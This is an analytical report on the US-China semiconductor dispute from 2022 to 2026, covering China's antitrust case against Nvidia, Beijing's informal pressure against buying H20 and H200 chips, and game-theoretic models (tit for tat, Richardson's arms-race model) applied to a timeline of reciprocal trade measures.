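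In early 2023, a Shanghai cloud company might have wanted the H100, then Nvidia's best accelerator, which American cloud companies could buy freely. Nvidia would have broken US law by shipping it without a licence, and BIS would have reviewed a licence application with a presumption of denial. If Nvidia had refused the order, SAMR could have called that discrimination against a Chinese customer. If Nvidia had offered the weaker H800 instead, the customer would still have received a worse product than its American competitors because it was Chinese.

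The stockpiling condition worsened the conflict, because BIS had put its 2022 rule into effect quickly to prevent stockpiling. Nvidia also could not ask SAMR for relief, because the six-year term had more than three years left.

It is less clear whether the conditions required sales that US law forbade, because the published terms allow either reading. A regulator could reasonably read a duty to supply on fair terms as covering only what a company can lawfully supply. The Anti-Monopoly Law also lets a dominant company refuse to deal if it has a justifiable reason, and avoiding a criminal offence at home is a fairly good one. SAMR could reply that Nvidia accepted the conditions knowing that American restrictions were likely, and that China has no duty to treat US law as an excuse.

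### How large a fine could be

The possible fine depends on which violation SAMR finds. For abuse of a dominant position, Article 57 of the Anti-Monopoly Law sets a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales, along with an order to stop the abuse and the confiscation of illegal gains.

Article 58 covers companies that carry out a merger in violation of the law. It does not mention breaches of merger conditions, but SAMR would most likely apply it to them. If the merger restricts or may restrict competition, the fine is up to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales, and SAMR can order the buyer to sell shares or assets to restore the situation before the merger. Otherwise, the maximum fine is 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Article 63 lets SAMR multiply these fines by two to five if the violation is especially serious.

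The highest fine is therefore

fine = 10% × previous year's sales × multiplier

The law does not say whether "sales" means Chinese or worldwide sales, or which event the preceding year is counted back from. SAMR's best-known case, against the online retailer Alibaba, offers some guidance. SAMR opened that investigation in December 2020 and in April 2021 fined Alibaba 4 per cent of its sales within China in 2019, the year before the investigation began. The same method would use Nvidia's 2023 sales in China. In its nearest financial year, which ended in January 2024, Nvidia reported $10.3 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong.

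| Sales used | Amount | Fine at 10% | Fivefold maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| China, year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Worldwide, year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $6.1 billion | $30.5 billion |

The first row is the most likely basis for a fine. At the 4 per cent rate applied to Alibaba, the fine would be about $410 million, or about two days of Nvidia's net profit, which was about $73 billion in the year to January 2025. An order to sell Mellanox would be much worse, since Nvidia has built its data-centre business around the combination of the two companies. But Mellanox's people and technology are largely in Israel, where SAMR has no power to enforce such an order, so it could only make Nvidia's business in China depend on compliance.

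### Does the case have merit?

A technical breach is quite plausible. Nvidia had accepted the conditions and they remained in force, but after October 2022 it could not supply Chinese customers as it supplied others, which breaches the supply condition if SAMR reads it strictly.

The case looks weak as competition policy. When a dominant company refuses to supply someone, it is normally trying to weaken a rival or raise its profits. But Nvidia lost sales by not supplying China, lobbied for permission to sell there, and left the market more open to Chinese chip designers such as Huawei. A fine would not get Chinese customers more chips, because the US government made the decision to withhold them. Evidence that Nvidia had forced customers to buy chips and networking gear together would make a much better case. SAMR may have such evidence but has not published any.

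The timing also suggests that Beijing is using the case as leverage. Nvidia's inability to supply its best chips was public knowledge from October 2022, yet SAMR waited 26 months and then acted within a week of a new package of US controls. It announced its preliminary finding in the middle of negotiations, three days after BIS had added another group of Chinese companies to the Entity List. Two such coincidences are harder to believe than one, so although SAMR probably has a real legal argument, Beijing very probably chose when to use it.

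### The Google and Qualcomm cases

SAMR opened an investigation of Google on 4 February 2025, the day new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. Google's search engine has been unavailable in mainland China since 2010, so the case probably concerned its Android software, which Chinese phone makers use. China reportedly dropped the case in mid-September 2025, during trade talks and within days of announcing the finding against Nvidia. SAMR had never set out its evidence or published a result. That and the timing make the case hard to explain as competition enforcement.

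The case against Qualcomm has more substance. SAMR announced it on 10 October 2025, the day after the large rare earth package. It concerns Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli company whose chips let cars communicate with each other. SAMR says it told Qualcomm in March 2024 to submit the purchase for approval. According to SAMR, Qualcomm replied that it would abandon the deal, then completed it in June 2025 without telling the regulator. If that is right, Qualcomm broke a simple procedural rule, regardless of when SAMR announced the case. The White House's account of the truce would cover this case too, but the Nvidia investigation was still open a year later, so the promise alone does not establish that the Qualcomm case is over.

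An earlier Chinese antitrust case, against Qualcomm, aimed to change the company's conduct. In February 2015, after an investigation of about 15 months, China fined Qualcomm 6.1 billion yuan ($975 million), 8 per cent of its 2013 sales in China, for abusing its dominance in phone patents. Qualcomm also agreed to charge lower royalties on phones sold in China, which benefited Chinese manufacturers. A verdict against Nvidia could hardly give them a comparable benefit while US law limits what Nvidia can sell.

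### The value of an unfinished case

Beijing can collect a fine only once, and a fine of $1 billion would not change Nvidia's behaviour much, but Beijing can maintain the threat of something worse with almost no effort. Nvidia's shares fell by about 2.5 per cent on the day SAMR's investigation became public, wiping out some $89 billion of market value, according to Fortune (2024). That is more than 80 times the likely maximum fine. Other news may have contributed to the fall, and share prices can recover, but investors were clearly afraid of more than the fine.

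Beijing can also offer to close an open case in return for an American concession, as it may have done with Google, without changing a law or giving up any revenue. Once SAMR has imposed a penalty, cancelling it would look like an admission that the case was political. While the case is open, Nvidia has a reason to press Washington for looser controls, and investigators can demand its internal documents.

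A verdict would also create problems for Beijing. SAMR would have to explain its reasoning, and Nvidia could challenge the decision in court. If SAMR ruled that a company breaks Chinese law by obeying American export controls, every foreign supplier with similar merger conditions would know it was exposed too. Some would comply more eagerly with Beijing, but others might decide to depend less on China, which is still trying to attract foreign investment.

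Delay is risky for Beijing, however, because the threat works only while Nvidia has something to lose in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that the company had stopped these sales, after Beijing had long pressed Chinese firms not to buy the chips. American law is therefore no longer the only reason Chinese customers go without Nvidia's chips, which weakens the company's defence. But Nvidia also has much less reason to fear exclusion from the Chinese market now that it has stopped selling its main product there, so Beijing may have held on to the case for too long.

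## Steering Chinese firms away from Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

Long before Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026, Chinese officials were trying to keep companies in China from buying them. In August 2025 they told firms to avoid the H20, weeks after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it again. In 2026 they let in only small numbers of the much more powerful H200, which the United States had approved for about ten Chinese buyers. Officials applied most of this pressure without publishing rules, so outsiders know of it mainly from anonymous sources and Nvidia's sales figures.

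### The 2023 ban on Micron

China had acted openly against an American chipmaker once before. On 31 March 2023 CAC, the cyberspace regulator, opened a cybersecurity review of the memory maker Micron. Japan announced its own controls on chipmaking machines the same day. On 21 May CAC announced that Micron's products had failed because of "relatively serious" security problems, which it did not specify. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the products.

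Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and some of it from Chinese makers such as YMTC, which the US had added to its Entity List five months earlier. Memory chips mostly store data, so they are an unlikely tool for spying, although solid-state drives run their own software.

The notice covered only infrastructure operators, but its effects spread further. In June 2023 Micron estimated that about half its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. It kept selling to Chinese phone and car makers.

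### A chip designed to fit under the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density (TPP divided by area) of about 2.9. At that density, a chip required a notification to BIS if its TPP was at least 2,400 and a full licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more. The H20's TPP was 1.3 per cent below the notification threshold, so it required neither.

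The H20 is a weak chip by this measure, with about 15 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100. But TPP does not cover memory, and the H20 can read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35. Memory speed matters for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read through the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can produce text faster for a single user. When the chip serves many users at once or trains a model, it uses each parameter it reads for many calculations, so the H100's greater computing speed matters much more.

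### From a licence requirement to a share of the revenue

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips, which closed the gap in the TPP test. Washington cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) instead describes the requirement as leverage in the tariff dispute, which was near its height that week. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use.

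Washington changed course in mid-July, when Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal that restarted shipments of rare earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed a further condition, under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

That arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. The company thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if politics allowed. It sold about $50 million worth, and the government's share of that would have been $7.5 million.

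### The back-door allegation

CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal, to explain "back-door" security risks in the H20. A back door is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device. CAC pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking in advanced chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

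Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Its head of security then argued in an article that building in such a weakness would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would require makers of export-controlled chips to build in a way to check where the chips are. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This gives only a maximum distance, because a slow network also delays the reply.

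Checking a chip's location does not require the ability to read its data or switch it off. Still, a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry about what such a law might lead to, because Nvidia supplies software updates for its chips long after selling them. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. This showed that CAC was right that the technology was feasible, although the software was much more limited than a back door.

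### What officials told Chinese companies

Bloomberg reported informal guidance against the H20 as early as September 2024, but Chinese companies kept buying the chip. Reports of a new push appeared within two weeks of the summons. Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025 that officials had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Reuters reported that officials had called in large internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, and asked why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. By late August, Nvidia had told some suppliers to halt H20 production.

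In mid-September, the same week as the preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia, the Financial Times reported that CAC had told companies to stop testing and ordering another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card Nvidia had made for China to comply with American limits. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports, first to enforce the guidance and then also to catch smuggled chips. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent built had to remove any foreign ones.

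These measures differ in legal force and in how well outsiders can confirm them.

| Form of pressure | Example | How outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Published ban | Micron, May 2023 | CAC's own notice |
| Informal guidance | H20, August 2025 | Anonymous sources, supported by Nvidia's sales |
| Customs checks | Port inspections, October 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| Case-by-case import approval | H200, 2026 | Anonymous sources, US testimony and Nvidia's sales |

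Informal guidance has practical advantages for Beijing. A published import ban could prompt a complaint at the World Trade Organization, where China would have to defend it as a security measure. Officials can also tighten or relax guidance without announcing anything, and a company instructed by phone has no formal decision to appeal. However, companies have to guess how firm an instruction is, which causes some confusion.

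The government's role is also hard to measure because companies may not have wanted the RTX Pro 6000D anyway. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese firms showed little interest in the card because they hoped Washington would soon allow a better one. The government's role is clearer with the H20. Chinese customers bought billions of dollars' worth of it in early 2025, but almost nothing once Washington was ready to license it again. Competition from Chinese chips may explain part of that fall, but is unlikely to explain why it was so sudden and almost complete.

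### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. Its total processing performance of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the threshold for a full licence.

BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Among other conditions, it capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

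Washington used an import tariff to collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the arrangement routed the chips through the United States on their way to China so that the government could charge the tariff on entry. An import duty avoids, at least in form, the constitutional problem with the H20 deal.

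Chinese officials now had to decide whether to let the chips in, and they sent mixed signals. In mid-January Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Few chips arrived after that. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

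Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee on 14 July 2026 that Nvidia had made "very few" shipments under its licences. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling the quantity "trivial". Kessler had a reason to stress how few chips had shipped, since many in Congress opposed the sales. But he also had access to the licence records, and his account agrees with the press reports about Beijing.

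### A few chips in, most of them in Hong Kong

The first sizeable deliveries came in August 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Each licensed company was allowed up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland and directed buyers towards Hong Kong. Mainland engineers could use the chips there remotely, much as they use rented chips abroad.

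Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the H200s stored there. By November about 600,000 were awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so running them all would take about 420 megawatts, or roughly 8 per cent of the city's average electricity demand, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

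Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If it charged $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, it sold about 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion at the same prices, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of it. The sales also seem to exceed the total that "several" companies had brought into the mainland, at about 10,000 chips each, and some of the difference may have stayed in Hong Kong.

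| Quarter ending | Chip | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | H20 | none |
| October 2025 | H20 | about $50 million |
| October 2026 | H200 and other licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion |

### Nvidia stops selling

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

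Chinese obstruction is one likely reason, but events in the United States may have mattered as much. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 deal for months, had resigned the week before. Technopolis News attributes his departure partly to an affair with the head of a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the affair brought heavier scrutiny of all Nvidia's sales in China. BIS had also issued new export rules the day before Kress spoke.

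On the day of the announcement, Nvidia said it had formed a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Bloomberg quotes the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The company gave no clearer reason, and his remark could refer to either the US or the Chinese government.

Stopping also cost Nvidia little. It reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and the licensed Chinese sales made up 2 per cent of it. Because Beijing had kept those sales low, Nvidia could give up the H200 business in China without investors noticing much. It could not have done so when China bought $4.6 billion of H20s in a quarter with total sales of $44 billion.

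### Chinese companies still want the chips

The companies under pressure have kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market at the end of October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers pay this much because Chinese chips cannot yet do everything the H200 can, and because their engineers already work with Nvidia's software.

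Chinese firms have also turned to weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. The card is designed for professional workstations and complies with US export limits, and the companies want it mainly for inference. Nvidia plans to begin commercial deliveries in early 2027.

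The $35 billion figure probably exaggerates real demand. One source said Nvidia had told its partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. At those rates the three companies would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth up to about $3.4 billion, and Beijing may still refuse to let them in. Even so, the orders suggest that the companies don't consider Chinese chips both good enough and easy to get.

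### Why refuse a chip that Washington will sell?

China's refusal of the H200 is an odd form of retaliation because it leaves Chinese companies short of computing power and does what the American politicians who opposed selling the chip to China wanted. Withholding gallium or magnets, by contrast, denies American companies something they need.

Judging by their timing, neither the guidance against the H20 nor the restrictions on the H200 looks like a response to a new American control. Both came after Washington had loosened its controls, whereas China announced its mineral controls of December 2024 and October 2025 just after Washington had tightened them.

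American officials who favoured the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and leave Huawei with less money to improve its own. If they were right, China's refusal denied the United States a strategic advantage as well as some revenue. A 25 per cent charge on the $2.4 billion of sales would come to about $600 million, a trivial sum for the US Treasury.

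#### Anger at American officials

On 15 July 2025, as the H20 was about to return to China, Lutnick said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips. He said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In August, the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found the remarks insulting and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

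This explains the timing in 2025 well, since CAC summoned Nvidia 16 days after the interview, but it explains much less about 2026. Officials who were only offended would probably have got over it by the time a far better chip was on offer. Lutnick had also announced a strategy of making China dependent, which gave any Chinese planner who believed him good reason to refuse the chips, insulted or not.

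#### Holding out for better chips

China may have turned down the H20 to get a stronger chip. If so, it succeeded, because Trump approved the H200 within four months of the guidance. Stan's sources say that Chinese companies passed over the RTX Pro 6000D because they hoped to get better chips, but that hope has since faded.

The government did not act as the companies hoped. Beijing held up the H200 for more than half a year, when a government that wanted better chips would have been expected to accept it. There is little sign that it was holding out for Blackwell. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials asked in the summer of 2025 for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. Huawei needs that memory to make its own accelerators, so the request suggests that officials cared more about building chips at home than about buying Nvidia's.

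#### Fear of back doors

China has some grounds for suspecting back doors in American chips. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 and published the following year described American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment bound for foreign buyers and planting surveillance tools in it. The August 2025 guidance was strongest for government and security work, where a back door would do the most harm. This distrust would also complicate any AI agreement that relied on chips to report how they are being used.

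Fear of back doors, however, is a weak explanation for the whole policy. Analysts estimate that Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, and CAC's summons did not tell them to switch those chips off. Beijing then let in some H200s for training the most advanced Chinese models, which are among the things it would most want to protect from American spies.

A cautious regulator might allow foreign chips for training only, because a company can train a model on a cluster with almost no outside connection, whereas inference servers exchange data with users all day. This would reduce the risk of spying or remote shutdown, but it would not help if the chips had to contact Nvidia regularly to keep working.

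#### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

The wish to build up Chinese chipmakers fits the pattern best. In July 2026 The Information reported, according to AsiaOne's article on the stockpile, that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips lag Nvidia's most in training and can replace them most easily in inference, so the policy allowed imports where Huawei could not meet demand and reserved the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

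It also explains why Beijing treated the two chips differently. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than five times as many as the H20, although it reads its memory somewhat more slowly. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had asked Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to compare their products with the chips Nvidia could sell in China, and had concluded that the Chinese ones were as good or better. Officials could turn away the H20 without losing much. The H200 was harder to give up, which is probably why they eventually let some in.

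American controls had already helped Chinese chipmakers. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times the figure a year earlier. This growth came before the August 2025 guidance, and the American halt on H20 sales in April probably helped. If Nvidia had resumed large-scale sales that summer, Cambricon and Huawei would have lost customers they had recently won.

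Beijing can protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia only to a limited extent, because they cannot yet produce enough chips. American controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory hold down their output, so they may take years to replace the Nvidia chips that Beijing turns away. H200 server prices tripled in a year, which gives some idea of the size of the shortage.

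## Whether the moves form an escalating tit-for-tat cycle

Analysts and journalists often describe the American and Chinese measures as an escalating tit-for-tat cycle. The phrase implies that each side responds to the other, that the responses get bigger, and that each response causes the next. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, China could respond to every American control with one of equal size, or both governments could tighten their controls every year for domestic reasons.

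### Tit for tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave "tit for tat" its exact meaning in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other many times. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Axelrod compares this to two countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if the barriers were removed, but neither wants to remove its own first.

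The winning program, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won a second tournament too, although the new entrants knew how the first had ended.

In game theory, tit for tat means matching the other player's last move, so it does not escalate. A government that followed it strictly would answer a new restriction with a comparable one and lift its own when the other side did.

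However, tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes, as the mathematician Stefan Geritz explains in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011). For example, one of two cooperating players might defect by accident, or wrongly believe that the other has defected.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
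| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

The players now take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can change the pattern. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on and get 1 point each a round. In a very long game with rare, random mistakes, the players spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both defecting. They then average 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had chosen every move by tossing a coin.

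The problem is solved if each player forgives a defection with some probability f. While the players are alternating, only one of them is due to retaliate in any round, so the feud ends with probability f each round. If f is one third, it lasts two more reprisals on average. A higher f would end feuds sooner but would also reward defecting. A player who defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and, if punished, loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). Defecting therefore brings no net gain on average as long as 3 × (1 − f) is at least 2, so f can be at most one third.

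The philosopher Patrick Grim credits Nowak and Sigmund with showing in 1992 that a generous version of tit for tat eventually beats the strict one when players make errors. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that contrition works even better once the other players have adapted to errors. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the reprisal without retaliating, so the cycle ends after one round.

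Such mistakes are easy to make with export controls, because one government may see a rule as routine while the other sees it as an attack. In May 2025, a day after the two countries agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes this guidance as a clarification of existing rules and reports that China then stopped rare earth exports entirely, although customs data show that some magnets still reached the United States that month. Washington responded with controls on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June the two governments negotiated an end to this round of reprisals. The episode is fairly close to Axelrod's game with a misread move, except that the reprisals were much larger than the guidance.

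### When responses grow and when they die out

The players in Axelrod's game can only cooperate or defect, so it can't show responses growing. A model by Lewis Fry Richardson can. Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, as Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts. His model is

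dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In an arms race, x and y are the two sides' levels of arms; here they are the severity of American and Chinese restrictions. The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the United States reacts to Chinese restrictions, a measures how much the cost of its own restrictions holds it back, and g is the grievance that pushes it to act regardless of what China does. The corresponding values for China are l, b and h.

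Suppose Chinese restrictions stay fixed at y. American ones then settle where dx/dt is zero, at x = (k/a)y + g/a. Each extra unit of Chinese restriction eventually produces k/a units of American restriction, and each extra American unit produces l/b Chinese ones. A new measure that goes all the way round therefore comes back multiplied by

(k/a) × (l/b) = kl/ab

If kl is less than ab, each round is smaller than the last and the restrictions settle at a steady level, but if it is greater, each round is larger and they grow without limit. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the same condition from the two equations.

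An overreaction by one side is not enough to show that a conflict is out of control. If Washington answered each unit of Chinese restriction with 1.1 units, and Beijing answered each American unit with 0.8, an American measure of size 100 would bring a Chinese response of 80, then an American one of 88, then a Chinese one of about 70. The exchange would die out even though Washington overreacted every time, because the product of the two rates is 0.88, which is less than 1. If Beijing began to answer one for one, the product would be 1.1 and the exchange would grow.

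A stable exchange can still leave both sides worse off. When a, b, g and h are all 1, each side settles at a level of 1 if neither reacts to the other, and at 2 if k and l are both 0.5.

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the size of the combined budget, the points fell almost exactly on a line whose slope implied an unstable race, but there were only four points. Smith adds that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as its arms industry, with neither side reacting to the other. Later studies have found limited evidence that equations of this type describe military spending. India and Pakistan were among the better examples, but the relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, about when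 both became nuclear powers. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting*, called this treatment of large groups "a caricature". The model is most useful here for showing what someone has to establish before calling an exchange explosive.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Richardson's equations leave out what each side believes about the other. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes two ways wrong beliefs can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility, and the threats they make in self-defence seem to confirm it. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how firmly other states will resist, and those states' concessions encourage the error.

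The two models lead to opposite advice, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. If the spiral model is right about China, China should relax when Washington loosens its controls and retaliate harder when Washington tightens them. If the deterrence model is right, China should ask for more after each concession and hold back when Washington stands firm. Beijing can apply the same models to Washington.

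Jervis warns that rising hostility does not by itself show that the spiral model applies. Misperceptions were common as the United States and Japan escalated through the 1930s until the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the basic conflict was over Japan's aim to dominate China, which the United States would not accept. The chip dispute may be similar, because the two governments' goals could lead them to clash even if they understood each other perfectly. China set out to build up its own chip industry in its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, as the Washington think tank FDD (2025) points out. By 2024, the stated aims of American policy included impairing that industry.

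### The moves from October 2022 to October 2025

The table lists the main Chinese measures and, where there is a plausible candidate, the foreign step that came just before each one. Each lag is the time between the two announcements. The table omits ordinary tariffs and most listings of individual companies.

| Possible trigger | Chinese move | Lag | Scope | Legal form | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
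| 7 Oct 2022, first US chip rule | 12 Dec 2022, complaint at the WTO | 66 days | US rules | Trade dispute | Chip control |
| 31 Mar 2023, Japanese tool controls | 31 Mar 2023, Micron review | Same day | One company | Cybersecurity review | Allied chip control |
| 30 June 2023, Dutch tool controls | 3 July 2023, gallium and germanium | 3 days | All countries | Licence | Allied chip control |
| 17 Oct 2023, US chip update | 20 Oct 2023, graphite | 3 days | All countries | Licence | Chip control |
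| None clear | 21 Dec 2023, rare earth processing technology | – | All countries | Ban | – |
| None clear | 15 Aug 2024, antimony | – | All countries | Licence | – |
| 2 Dec 2024, US package | 3 Dec 2024, gallium, germanium and antimony | 1 day | United States | Ban | Chip control |
| 2 Dec 2024, US package | 9 Dec 2024, Nvidia investigation | 7 days | One company | Antitrust | Chip control |
| 1 Feb 2025, US tariffs | 4 Feb 2025, five more minerals | 3 days | All countries | Licence | Tariff |
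| 2 Apr 2025, US tariffs | 4 Apr 2025, seven rare earths | 2 days | All countries | Licence | Tariff |
| 13 May 2025, US guidance on Huawei chips | May 2025, rare earth shipments held back | Unclear | All countries | Informal | Chip control |
| 15 July 2025, Lutnick's remarks on the H20 | 31 July 2025, Nvidia summoned | 16 days | One company | Security inquiry | Official's remarks |
| 12 Sept 2025, Entity List additions | 15 Sept 2025, finding against Nvidia | 3 days | One company | Antitrust | Entity List |
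| 29 Sept 2025, Affiliates Rule | 9 Oct 2025, rare earth package | 10 days | All countries, including foreign-made goods | Licence | Entity List |

Chip controls come before half of these moves, but the most damaging one, the rare earth licences of April 2025, followed tariffs.

### Are the moves reciprocal?

In seven of the 11 pairs with a known lag, the Chinese measure came no more than three days after the US or allied step. Even if Washington and its allies took a provocative step every month, a Chinese measure announced on a random date would have only about a one in eight chance of following one that closely. The table makes the tit-for-tat theory look stronger than it is because the triggers, such as the Dutch rules for the gallium controls, were chosen with hindsight, but seven out of 11 is still hard to explain by chance.

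Cory Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that China intends its responses to foreign threats to be "symbolically and materially tit-for-tat retaliation", and gave the 2023 gallium and germanium licences as an example. Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* also treats the licences as a response to the chip controls. But CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* says the December 2024 ban was the first time China restricted minerals in direct response to technology controls. The later date is the safer starting point, because the motives for the 2023 licences were mixed. The website China-US Focus called the 2024 response "uncharacteristically swift".

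Quick replies make sense in Axelrod's game. He had expected that players should be slow to anger, but the tournaments showed that a late response lets the other player conclude that defecting is worthwhile.

China can rarely retaliate with matching measures because it has no better chips to withhold. The closest match in the dispute was over shipping. MLex reported that in October 2025 China announced special port fees on American ships, timed to start the same day as new American charges on Chinese ships.

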